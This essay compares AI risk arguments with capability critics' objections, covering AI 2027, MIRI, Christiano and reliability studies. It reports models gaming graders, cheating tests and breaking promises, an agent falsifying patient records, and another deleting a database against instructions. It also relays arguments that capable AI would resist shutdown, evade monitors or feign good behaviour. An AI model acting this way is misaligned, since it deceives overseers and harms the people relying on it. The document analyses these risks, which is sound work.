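MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction that Yudkowsky wrote with five others, argues that AI progress will not stop at human ability because it has not stopped there before. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match of the board game Go against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days. MIRI adds that the width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains, while a company can give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting more chips.

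*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) turns the premise into a story. The team wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Bengio warned that nobody can foresee the future, but recommended the scenario as a way to notice important questions.

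The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds AI mainly to speed up AI research. In early 2026 its model Agent-1 helps it improve training methods 50% faster, although the model still fails at simple long tasks. By January 2027 Agent-2 can triple the pace. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to break into other computers and copy itself onto them. Later that year, the company's systems overtake people at every task. In one ending the race continues and humanity dies out. In the other, OpenBrain discovers that a later model, Agent-4, has the wrong aims and shuts it down, but this ending still leads to what Rodriguez and Cox call an irreversible concentration of power.

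A long, detailed story is less likely to come true than any single part of it, and *AI 2027* presents its scenario as one of many possible futures. Its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for strong AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. The detail is useful mainly because critics can dispute particular steps, such as the claim that AI can speed up its own development.

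Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training models on human ratings, heads the Alignment Research Center, and recently joined OpenAI's board. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was a reasonable chance that within a year companies would produce AI much better than people at almost everything (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

A capability critic can object that Go is an unusually easy case. A computer can play the game against itself millions of times, and each game has a clear winner, but few jobs are like that. When Patel predicted superintelligence by 2030, a reader named Jim asked whether Patel had a real job in which he used AI every day. Jim did, and he wrote that "this is not what I am seeing at all". In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) conceded that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive,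 and that it was "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 could already automate all office work.

But Jim's experience is evidence about present systems, while the premise is about later ones and doesn't set a date for them. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces interviews with 20 people who work on AI safety and governance, quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as saying that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the same interviewer that if strong AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years, many people should be working on it now. Leaving out the date makes the premise much easier to defend, but it also makes the whole argument less alarming, since a slower arrival would leave more time to solve the problems that the other premises describe.

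### Training does not reliably give them the intended aims

An "aim" here is a pattern in what a system does, and doesn't require feelings or desires. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which plays towards a win whatever its opponent does. Bender's objection that language models understand nothing doesn't refute this premise, because Stockfish has an aim in this sense without understanding anything.

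Developers train a language model's behaviour rather than writing it line by line. They choose a procedure that adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the model's outputs score well. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain trains Agent-1 to follow a written list of rules and principles but has no way to check whether the training worked. The model might be honest in general, or only about things the company can verify. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo says that nobody at real companies currently decides what values an AI has either, because nobody has worked out how to specify them.

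MIRI compares training an AI to natural selection, which favoured whatever helped people's ancestors reproduce. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar and fat, which was once a good guide to nutrition but now leads them to junk food. Training that rewards high scores could likewise produce a system that pursues something that was merely correlated with high scores during training.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn something else, such as doing whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of these it has learned.

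Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader favoured a certain style of code, such as double quotation marks, and OpenAI's leadership favoured the alternative. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculated

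*gap = R(grader for, leadership against) − R(grader against, leadership for)*

where R is the share of answers that use the style. A positive gap means the model sided with the grader. (The researchers reported most gaps in log-odds, a scale on which a change from 90% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 59%.)

The documents had to describe two parties with opposing tastes, because in early trials they described only one party's taste and the models inferred that everyone else shared it. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's taste in each task's instructions, because a capable model may recognise that as a test.

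The researchers checked the method on three models, each trained to please a different party: the grader, the users or the leadership. On short tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute mainly to weak training of that model.

They then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one long run of reinforcement learning. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional European law. Their choices among users, leadership and the law changed much less.

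The pattern also appeared in a task that tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping its word and finishing the job. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For the early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

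This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more inclined to please its grader. It is weaker evidence about the products people use, since these snapshots had no safety training. The increase was also small or uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks. The 87% figure is also easy to misread, because the late snapshot had broken its promise about that often before it saw any documents. The documents' main effect was therefore to make it honest when honesty was rewarded. A developer might find this reassuring, but it gives no reason to expect honesty when no grader is present or when the model can fool the grader.

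*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) explains why penalties may not stop an AI agent from breaking safety rules. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for each task it completes, and completes half of its tasks if it obeys the rules but 90% if it breaks them. Breaking the rules then earns it an extra 4 points per attempted task on average. If a monitor catches one violation in five, the penalty must be more than 20 points before obeying earns more. If further training teaches the agent to evade the monitor, so that only one violation in twenty is caught, the penalty must be more than 80. Baum concludes that, under the current approach, more training can make a system less safe.

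Some of this looks like the ordinary bad engineering that Raji and colleagues describe. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which coding agents had a written specification and a test that contradicted it. Two Claude models followed the specification. The other five models cheated to pass the test 88% of the time overall. The researchers then added a sentence saying which should take priority, and no model cheated in 280 attempts. In all but one of these attempts, the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict.

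A capability critic can fairly say that the agents behaved badly because the developers gave them bad instructions. Risk researchers can answer that the added sentence worked because someone had foreseen that conflict, and nobody can foresee every conflict. The original instructions also contained a prohibition, which some agents dismissed as a rule for "the normal case".

### Systems with the wrong aims would gain power or resist correction

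Risk researchers base this premise on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) said there was no reason to expect machines to share a human lust for power, but that nearly all goals are easier to reach with more resources. It credited this argument about resources to a 2008 paper by Omohundro.

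The same reasoning applies to being switched off or given a different goal. If a system's goal is to move a ball up a hill, someone who tries to do either is an obstacle, just like someone who stands in the way. MIRI concludes that a sufficiently capable system would resist both, even without any instinct for survival, because either would make the ball less likely to reach the top.

MIRI asks readers to imagine advanced AI as at least equal to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people and never rest. These scientists would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) predict that humanity would lose to such an opponent as easily as the best human players lose to chess programs.

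In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Christiano said that an AI system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government then took drastic steps to shut the system down, the public might not be able to tell whether AI was the problem or whether officials or technology companies were abusing it.

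The chess comparison is limited because both players start with the same pieces, while an AI system starts with only the money, equipment and access that people give it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as the difference between capability and power. Instrumental convergence is also only a claim about what would be useful to a system, which doesn't have to pursue it. For example, a system that books a flight can stop when it has the ticket.

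*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* replies that people will want AI to do new science that would take a person years, not just book flights. A system doing such work would have to overcome obstacles and would have many chances to do something irreversible. The paper says a system could be capable enough to do this work, and to cause a catastrophe, without being superintelligent. MIRI adds that a company could make an AI harmless by burying it underground with no network connection, but that it would then be useless. People will give these systems access because they want results.

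That answers the point about access well, but MIRI has more trouble with the time that experiments take. It admits that thinking 10,000 times faster doesn't produce technology 10,000 times faster. It expects a superintelligence to plan like the designers of space probes, who replace most tests with careful thought and simulation. But those designers rely on physics that other people have already tested, and a plan that depends on unfamiliar biology or on how governments react would have less tested knowledge to rely on.

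### People will not stop it in time

Christiano thinks that AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, and that "our brakes" may already be too weak for that. He told his Toronto audience that each company keeps going, even when it recognises problems, because it expects the others to keep going. He thinks one of the most likely ways to reach an extremely bad situation is for the United States to decide that further development is unsafe after an adversary has already obtained the technology. He told Patel that the leading companies' security is too weak to keep the technology from an adversary, so if a company delayed a dangerous model, someone might steal it or the methods for building it.

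The same problem appears in *AI 2027*, where Chinese intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's model. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind, so it would lose its lead if it paused even briefly.

Political decisions may not reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI's opportunities rather than its risks have driven many political decisions in 2025 and 2026. He partly blames people who demanded extreme measures in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify them.

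Bender objects to calling AI inevitable, because companies choose to build it and governments can restrain them. Most risk researchers would agree, since they hope to slow or stop the development of more powerful AI. Christiano wants companies to stop training bigger models now, while safeguards improve. MIRI wants a worldwide ban. Kokotajlo's group published a plan, *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China verify each other's compliance with a slowdown and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

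Narayanan and Kapoor disagree more deeply, because they think people can intervene at many steps between a new capability and its effects. The premise they dispute is probably false if those steps take decades, but much more plausible if they take months and mostly happen inside a company's own data centres.

### Large-scale harm from weaker systems

Someone who rejects the whole argument so far can still expect AI to do great harm. A criminal can misuse a system that does exactly what it is told, so nothing has to be wrong with its aims. In *AI 2027*, the training that teaches Agent-1 to program and use the web also makes it a good hacker, and its scientific knowledge could help terrorists design biological weapons. OpenBrain assures the government that the model will refuse malicious requests.

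The capability-reliability gap gives little protection against hackers. A tool that breaks into a system on 1% of independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. But unreliable advice is a real obstacle to someone building a biological weapon, who can't try 300 times. Each attempt is slow and dangerous, and it may be hard to tell which step went wrong.

Harm can also come from people trusting unreliable systems to run important services. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested agents in simulated workplaces. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, had a target for patient satisfaction in a health service. It overwrote the records to raise the least satisfied patients' scores from 80–84 to 90–93. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused to overcharge patients when its instructions required it to meet a billing target.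 But when it had only a financial incentive, it rewrote the programs that assign and check billing codes so that more treatments qualified for higher payments.

A real hospital might make bad decisions for months based on records like these. The damage would be much greater if many hospitals depended on the same model. Suppose 100 hospitals use different models, and each model fails on one day in a hundred. About one hospital has trouble on a typical day, and its neighbours can take its patients. If all 100 use the same model, they all have trouble at once on one day in a hundred.

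In an article that DebateUS reposted, Tobias Adrian and two colleagues at the International Monetary Fund warn that when many financial institutions rely on a few AI models, cloud providers or software platforms, a single exploited weakness does more damage. Banks also share digital infrastructure with energy and telecommunications companies, so an attack could spread between these industries, disrupt payments and force financial institutions to sell assets at a loss.

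Both routes could harm millions of people, though neither leads easily to human extinction. The second route gets more dangerous as the systems get worse, if people keep trusting them. Raji and colleagues' complaint that AI products do not work is therefore one reason to worry about that route.

### Why today's failures do not settle the argument

After the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, David Sacks said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Obsolete found that the risk researchers it interviewed had barely changed their minds. Most expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before, and one, Jeffrey Ladish, said, "Thank God we have more time."

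The risk researchers' reasoning is mostly sound. A foolish mistake shows what one model can't do, but it is weak evidence about later models unless there is reason to think the fault is permanent, as Marcus believes about the failure to learn general rules. MIRI also expects weak AI to have a mixture of superhuman and subhuman skills, so foolish mistakes are consistent with its view. And some failures support the risk researchers' case. An agent that falsifies patients' scores to reach a target does its job badly, but it is also an example of training that did not produce the intended aims.

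The argument for catastrophe goes wrong when no result could count against it. If bad behaviour in a test is taken as proof that alignment has failed, but good behaviour counts for nothing, testing can only make people more afraid. MIRI says that a superintelligence could easily "lay low and act nice" until it had a chance to seize power, and that no amount of testing in artificial settings could show that it was friendly. Good behaviour in such settings is indeed weak evidence, just as a bank learns little about a clerk's honesty by watching him with an empty till. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats the problem more carefully. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) separates situations in which an AI system could succeed at going rogue from those in which it could not, and asks how developers can make good behaviour in the second kind carry over to the first.

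Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He says he would probably trust the considered values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, over those of a typical person, but he remains very worried about later models. These views are consistent, but anyone who holds both should be able to say what result would reassure them. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that Christiano might have described much the same future in 2016, apart from the timing. That could mean Christiano understood the problem early, or that ten years of evidence had little chance of changing his mind.

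Risk researchers can make their claims testable by saying in advance what evidence would count against them. Højmark and colleagues predicted that reinforcement learning would make models more sensitive to the grader, and the prediction would have failed if their later snapshots had shown no such change. Christiano gives superintelligence about a one in three chance of arriving within a year if companies don't slow down. One year without superintelligence would count only slightly against that estimate, but several in a row would count heavily.

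In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil disagreed about how well future AI would treat people, and about how much it matters that today's systems mostly seem nice. A risk researcher who gives no weight to how today's systems behave needs to name other evidence that would be reassuring. Such evidence might come from examining the models' internals, if researchers could identify what goal a system is pursuing and show that the goal stays the same when nothing is grading the system.

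## Which claims contradict each other and which do not

Two claims contradict each other only if they cannot both be true. "AI fails at routine tasks" and "AI may become dangerous" can both be true, because an agent that mishandles expense reports this year may have a dangerous successor in five years. Other pairs of claims do conflict, however carefully they are worded.

Two claims about AI that seem to conflict may both be true if they differ in any of several details that people usually leave out. These details are whether a claim is about present or later systems, average or worst-case behavior, laboratory tests or real use, and what a system can do or what it does reliably.

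| A capability critic's claim | A risk researcher's claim | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents fail at routine tasks. | AI may become dangerous. | Yes. Present systems may fail and later ones may be dangerous. |
| AI makes too many mistakes to save much work. | AI could cause a rare disaster. | Yes. The average says little about the worst case. |
| High test scores do not show that AI can do a job. | Tests may miss dangerous abilities. | Yes. A test can mislead in either direction. |
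| AI agents are not dependable enough to work alone. | AI agents can do more every year. | Yes. Ability can grow faster than dependability. |
| AI spreads slowly through the economy. | A system inside one company could soon become dangerous. | Yes. It could do harm before most firms use it. |
| Talk of superintelligence does harm. | Superintelligence is a real danger. | Yes. A true warning can have bad effects. |
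| Language models alone cannot reach strong AGI. | Strong AGI is likely by 2030. | Yes, if other methods supply what is missing in time. |
| No successor to these methods can reach strong AGI. | Strong AGI is likely by 2030. | No. |
| AI that does AI research will not lead to superintelligence. | AI that does AI research will soon lead to superintelligence. | No. |
| People can control very capable AI without solving alignment. | Other controls will fail on AI far more capable than people. | No. |

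### Claims that only seem to conflict

A complaint about present AI conflicts with a forecast about later AI only if the fault will last. Marcus argues that it will, but most people who complain about a chatbot's mistakes don't argue this.

Someone can also deny that superintelligence is coming and still think the companies pursuing it are dangerous. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport says that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot build superintelligence, but that trying to win a race to it makes them reckless. He compares OpenAI's hacking experiments last summer to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one avoids crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". A risk researcher could accept everything he says about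 the companies' conduct and disagree only with his forecast.

The difference between average and worst-case behaviour is easiest to see in a routine task. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 essay written jointly by the two works' authors, gives the example of a human travel agent who has to get a customer to Paris. The travel agent may pick an inconvenient flight, but will not book one to London by accident. An AI agent might book most flights correctly, then get lost in a website, book nothing, and report that it has finished.

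*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% could still have a good average score.

Laboratory tests can make AI look better or worse than it is. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that a benchmark needs precisely specified tasks that a computer can mark. Companies can train models on that kind of task, so scores may rise faster than usefulness. On SWE-bench, a well-known programming benchmark, the software's maintainers do not accept most of the solutions that pass. But an agent can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as a website that asks visitors to prove they are human. Benchmarks also rarely allow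 the money or human help an agent would need to do its best. A critic who cites the rejected code and a risk researcher who worries about hidden abilities can therefore both be right.

Rabanser and colleagues have measured the gap between able and dependable. They tested 15 models, released over about 24 months, on 165 general tasks that needed web browsing and work with files, and on 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, and also reworded the instructions and made the agents' tools fail at random. One of their measures is outcome consistency. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is

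*(2p − 1)²*

and its overall consistency is the average across tasks.

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan gave the example of two agents that each have 70% accuracy. A steady agent always succeeds at 70% of the tasks and always fails at the others, so *p* is always 1 or 0 and its consistency is 1. An erratic agent has a 70% chance of success at every task, so its consistency is 0.16. A company could give the steady agent the tasks it can do, but would have to check all of the erratic agent's work. Narayanan said that none of the agent benchmarks his team looked at distinguished between the two agents.

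Accuracy rose sharply over those 24 months, but he reported that reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Newer models did get better at estimating how likely they were to be right, and they broke the customer-service rules much less often. The study used only two benchmarks and did not include models released in autumn 2026. Still, it supports both the claim that AI can do much more than before and the claim that AI is not yet dependable, for the same models over the same period.

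### An invented tool that disappoints and does harm

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people give an AI agent 10 million tasks a day, each with 100 steps. The agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake spoils the task. It then succeeds at 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its tasks. Suppose also that one task in 100 million ends in a serious failure, such as the loss of a hospital's records. The expected number of serious failures is

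*10,000,000 tasks a day × 1/100,000,000 = 0.1 a day*

or one every ten days on average.

The tool's users have good reason to be disappointed, since about 6.3 million tasks go wrong every day, but almost none of these users will see a serious failure. Someone who gave the tool 20 tasks a day for ten years would have less than a one in a thousand chance of causing one. An official who counted serious failures across all users would find about 36 a year. The user and the official would describe the same tool very differently, and both would be right.

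Making the agent more reliable might not reduce the number of serious failures. If it got each step right 99.9% of the time, it would finish about 90% of its tasks. But if people then used it ten times as much and the rate of serious failures per task did not change, there would be one serious failure a day. The developers would have to cut the rate to one in a billion tasks to get back to one every ten days. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator has a similarly low target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

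The result depends heavily on the assumed serious failure rate of one in 100 million, and nobody knows the real rate. It may fall as models improve, as the drop in broken customer-service rules suggests. It is also very hard to measure, because a tester would have to watch about 300 million tasks without a serious failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100 million. The example also does not cover extinction. It describes repeated accidents that people can learn from, but humanity could not learn from an AI takeover that killed everyone.

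### Claims that cannot both be true

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. This forecast contradicts the claim that no successor to present methods can reach strong AGI, unless someone invents an unrelated method and gets it working within about four years.

Newport says that enlarging language models "won't be nearly enough" for superintelligence. Patel could agree, because he has conceded that today's models lack basic learning abilities, but he expects AI systems that do AI research to find what is missing. Newport rejects this as an old science-fiction idea that lets people avoid technical details. So the two can agree that something is missing, but they disagree about whether AI can supply it soon.

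Other statements are less sceptical than they sound. In the interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), Cerf suggested that Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who has long criticised the term "artificial intelligence", considered superintelligence absurd. Jordan replied that it was "not absurd" but a science-fiction term, and that it was "very, very harmful" for such talk to dominate public debate. That is mainly a claim about the effects of talking about superintelligence. A risk researcher could reply that the topic deserves the attention, but would need a different argument to show that the attention does no harm.

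Slow economic change from AI is also compatible with a fast catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments overlap very little, so a reader can accept one without the other. For example, someone could expect hospitals and law firms to take decades to reorganise around AI and still fear that a company will lose control of a system in its own data centre next year.

### How much of the gap comes from capability

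A second invented example separates disagreement about how capable AI will become from disagreement about danger. It multiplies three probabilities, where the second and third are conditional on the earlier events happening.

| Invented probabilities | Sceptic | Worried researcher | How many times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds very capable AI. | 2% | 80% | 40 |
| It has harmful aims or people put it to harmful uses. | 25% | 62.5% | 2.5 |
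| Nobody stops it. | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
| All three happen. | 0.1% | 25% | 250 |

If the sceptic accepted the researcher's 80% for capability but kept the other two numbers, the sceptic's answer would be 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 4%. Capability therefore accounts for a factor of 40 in the gap between their answers, and the other two questions together account for a factor of 6.25.

Measured in percentage points, changing the sceptic's view of capability closes only about 4 points of the gap and leaves about 21. But differences in points depend on where the calculation starts. If the worried researcher adopts the sceptic's 2% for capability, the researcher's answer falls from 25% to about 0.6%, a drop of more than 24 points. The answer changes by a factor of 40 in both directions, so the factor is the better measure here.

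The sceptic now sees a 4% chance of disaster, which is no longer very reassuring, but still thinks that AI will probably have acceptable aims and that people would probably stop it if it didn't. The swap may even understate the change, because a sceptic who gave a 20% chance that nobody stops it may have been imagining a fairly clumsy machine. That sceptic might choose a higher number for a machine that can outthink its owners.

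The example also shows why two people can see the same AI progress and react differently. Someone who doubted AI mainly because they thought models weren't capable should have changed their mind a good deal in 2026, when models proved famous conjectures. Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis never depended on models being weak, and they wrote in 2025 that a breakthrough the next day should not make anyone more sceptical of it. Their position is consistent, but it means a risk researcher cannot change their minds just by pointing to better models.

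### The agreement between two rival forecasts

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed workshop on whether AI could automate AI research. The attendees included Kapoor; Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*; and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. They spent two days looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none.

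Carlini then brought them together with Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Narayanan and wrote a first draft of a joint essay, based on conversations at the workshop and elsewhere. The others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The essay, published in Asterisk, includes forecasts with dates and a list of policies that all of them support, but its two conditional agreements show most clearly where they disagree.

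They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. When a system learns to do one task, the people who did it can move to another. When AI automates part of AI research, the other parts still limit the pace, so progress speeds up but doesn't explode. Industries hand over tasks gradually, as they come to trust the systems and build what they need to use them. The essay also says that AI at this stage will mostly be a tool and won't work alone for long periods. METR's 27-hour result fits poorly with the claim about working alone.

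They also agreed that AI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. The essay compares strong AGI to "humans in the cloud" who work faster and more cheaply than real ones. People who lost one task to such a system could not count on keeping the next, because the system could learn that one too.

People can accept both conditionals while disagreeing completely about what will happen, just as they can agree that rain would cancel a match without agreeing on whether it will rain. The agreed claim about strong AGI is also nearly true by definition, since a world full of tireless experts who cost less than people could hardly be normal. Even so, the agreements were useful because they moved the argument from whether present AI is impressive to whether strong AGI will arrive soon.

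Each side added a qualification. *AI 2027* suggests that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if it matches top humans at many jobs well before it does so at nearly all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think that whether something counts as strong AGI depends on both the system and its surroundings. They expect a company to need repeated feedback from the real world to create it, not just larger models built in a laboratory, and this would slow development. They think their framework might still be useful if strong AGI came gradually. The two sides could therefore look at the same new system and disagree about whether it was strong AGI.

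The essay represents only its six authors' views. Bender and Hanna did not agree that AI resembles the internet or electricity, and MIRI did not agree that AI before strong AGI is normal.

### Two faulty inferences

An experiment by Kapoor and colleagues is a good counterexample to two inferences some people make about AI: that it is harmless because it makes mistakes, and that it works as advertised because it is dangerous.

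In one test, an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to write the program, post a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and pass Apple's review. Along the way, it forgot where to find the right login details and invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. A person had to step in to deal with one of these errors. The whole run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app accounted for only $25, and the agent spent most of the rest checking whether Apple had approved it.

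An employer would not want an assistant that invents phone numbers and spends hundreds of dollars checking on a form, but a spammer might not care. The researchers saw that people could use agents like this to submit thousands of apps, and they warned Apple a month before publishing. The same agent could be too unreliable for an employer and still do harm when used by spammers.

Sometimes an AI system causes harm by making a mistake. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They argue that the reliability an agent needs depends on how much it does on its own. An agent that fails unpredictably at 10% of its tasks may be useful if a person checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

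AI can be dangerous without being useful, because a hacker needs only one success, while a customer wants the product to work nearly every time. Jobs also include more than the part AI does best. Narayanan said in his keynote that writing and fixing code was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for it afterwards. An agent could therefore be very good at attacking software and still be unable to replace the engineers who maintain it.

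Similarly, a company's motive to exaggerate does not make its claims false, any more than a drug company's profits show that its drug does not work. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) mentions Anthropic's approaching sale of shares while discussing claims that AI is speeding up the company's research. The sale gives Anthropic a reason to exaggerate and readers a reason to ask for better evidence.

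### The cruxes that remain

The disagreement about where strong AGI can come from would remain even if everyone chose their words carefully. Progress could be very fast if a laboratory can produce it, but if it needs years of trial and error in real workplaces, people will see it coming and have time to respond. A reader of the joint essay suggested testing whether an AI system could handle complicated travel bookings after seeing 10 examples or would need 10,000. A system that quickly learned many unfamiliar jobs from a few examples would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If agents kept needing thousands of examples for each new job, that would be a reason to expect slower progress than *AI 2027* forecasts.

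They also disagree about recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems does the research that produces a better one. Kokotajlo's group treats it as a crux. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor did not, because they thought limits outside the software mattered more. The futurist Ramez Naam also takes the sceptical side in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

Narayanan has since given self-improvement a larger place in the argument. He told the Seoul conference that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, which self-improvement might cause. In a September 2026 note, he wrote that people can stay in control without checking every task if they can oversee the process at enough points, but that "full" self-improvement can break this balance. He still doubts that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. But both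 sides now care whether AI companies can or should make AI self-improvement fully automatic, though they expect different results if that happens.

More data may not settle the disagreement. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that people with strong views at the CSET workshop fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated AI research, and the other expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. The groups made different assumptions about how AI research works, so they could interpret the same new data differently. Much of the evidence is also internal to AI companies. Salvaggio notes that when METR estimated how much AI had sped up progress at Anthropic, the company redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Even so, the workshop's participants broadly agreed that an extreme acceleration is possible and that people should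 prepare for it now.

The remaining disagreement is whether people can control a very capable AI system that they have failed to align. Both sides of the joint essay say that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not rely on alignment alone. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". *AI 2027* predicts that such control will fail only once AI is far more capable than people. Tests on present models can therefore count against Narayanan and Kapoor more easily than against *AI 2027*. If ordinary safeguards keep failing on today's agents, control is harder than Narayanan and Kapoor thought. But safeguards that hold would fit both views, and the question would stay open until someone tested them on a much more capable system.

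## How each side's predictions have turned out

Both sides made predictions about 2025 and 2026 that anyone can now check, but risk researchers made far more of them. *AI 2027* gives figures period by period, whereas many capability critics describe what is wrong with the AI industry without giving dates. In *The Reverent in the Right*, Ben Recht (2026) defends the critics' approach, arguing that criticism is a diagnosis rather than a forecast. He says the critiques on a 2019 AI reading list remain valid even though they predate GPT-2, an early language model. His description fits claims such as Bender's that talk of AI helps a few companies gain power. But the claim that models cannot improve is a forecast and can turn out wrong.

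### Ed Zitron's forecasts

Ed Zitron is one of the most widely quoted sceptics of the AI boom. He runs a public relations firm, hosts a podcast about the technology industry and writes a newsletter with more than 80,000 subscribers, according to a *Wired* profile quoted in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026). Zitron believes that AI has little use and that the business of selling it will collapse.

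In 2026, the programmer Dan Luu reviewed Zitron's record in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking it to favour right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the linked posts and rejected some of ChatGPT's interpretations. Luu also dropped predictions that were untestable or almost certain to come true, such as one that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI already expected to spend more than it earned, so it had little alternative to raising the money, which it did. A Reddit user on a pro-AI forum had counted the same post as a failed prediction of collapse.

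Zitron's remaining predictions turned out badly. In November 2024 he called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 it was 30% higher than a year earlier. He said Google's forecast of 500 million users for Gemini was so unrealistic that its chief executive should have lost his job, but Gemini reached 750 million. He expected the company behind Cursor, an AI code editor, to sell at a fire-sale price and thought even $10 billion was implausible, but it sold this year for $60 billion. He also said the AI bubble would burst by the end of June 2026, yet Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market in November.

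Zitron's claims about what language models can do matter more to this dispute than his claims about share prices, and the strong version of his criticism has proved wrong. In 2024 and 2025 he repeatedly said that the models could not improve further, for fundamental reasons. In January 2026 he said they were basically the same as a year before.

Zitron also expressed great confidence, which makes the mistakes worse. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which for a single prediction is

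*(p − outcome)²*

where *p* is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. Someone who says 99.9% scores almost zero when right and 0.998 when wrong, so a few confident mistakes ruin a record. Luu judges that Zitron would do very poorly on any rule of this kind. Zitron rarely gives numbers, however, so Luu had to infer the probabilities from phrases such as the one about sacking Google's chief executive.

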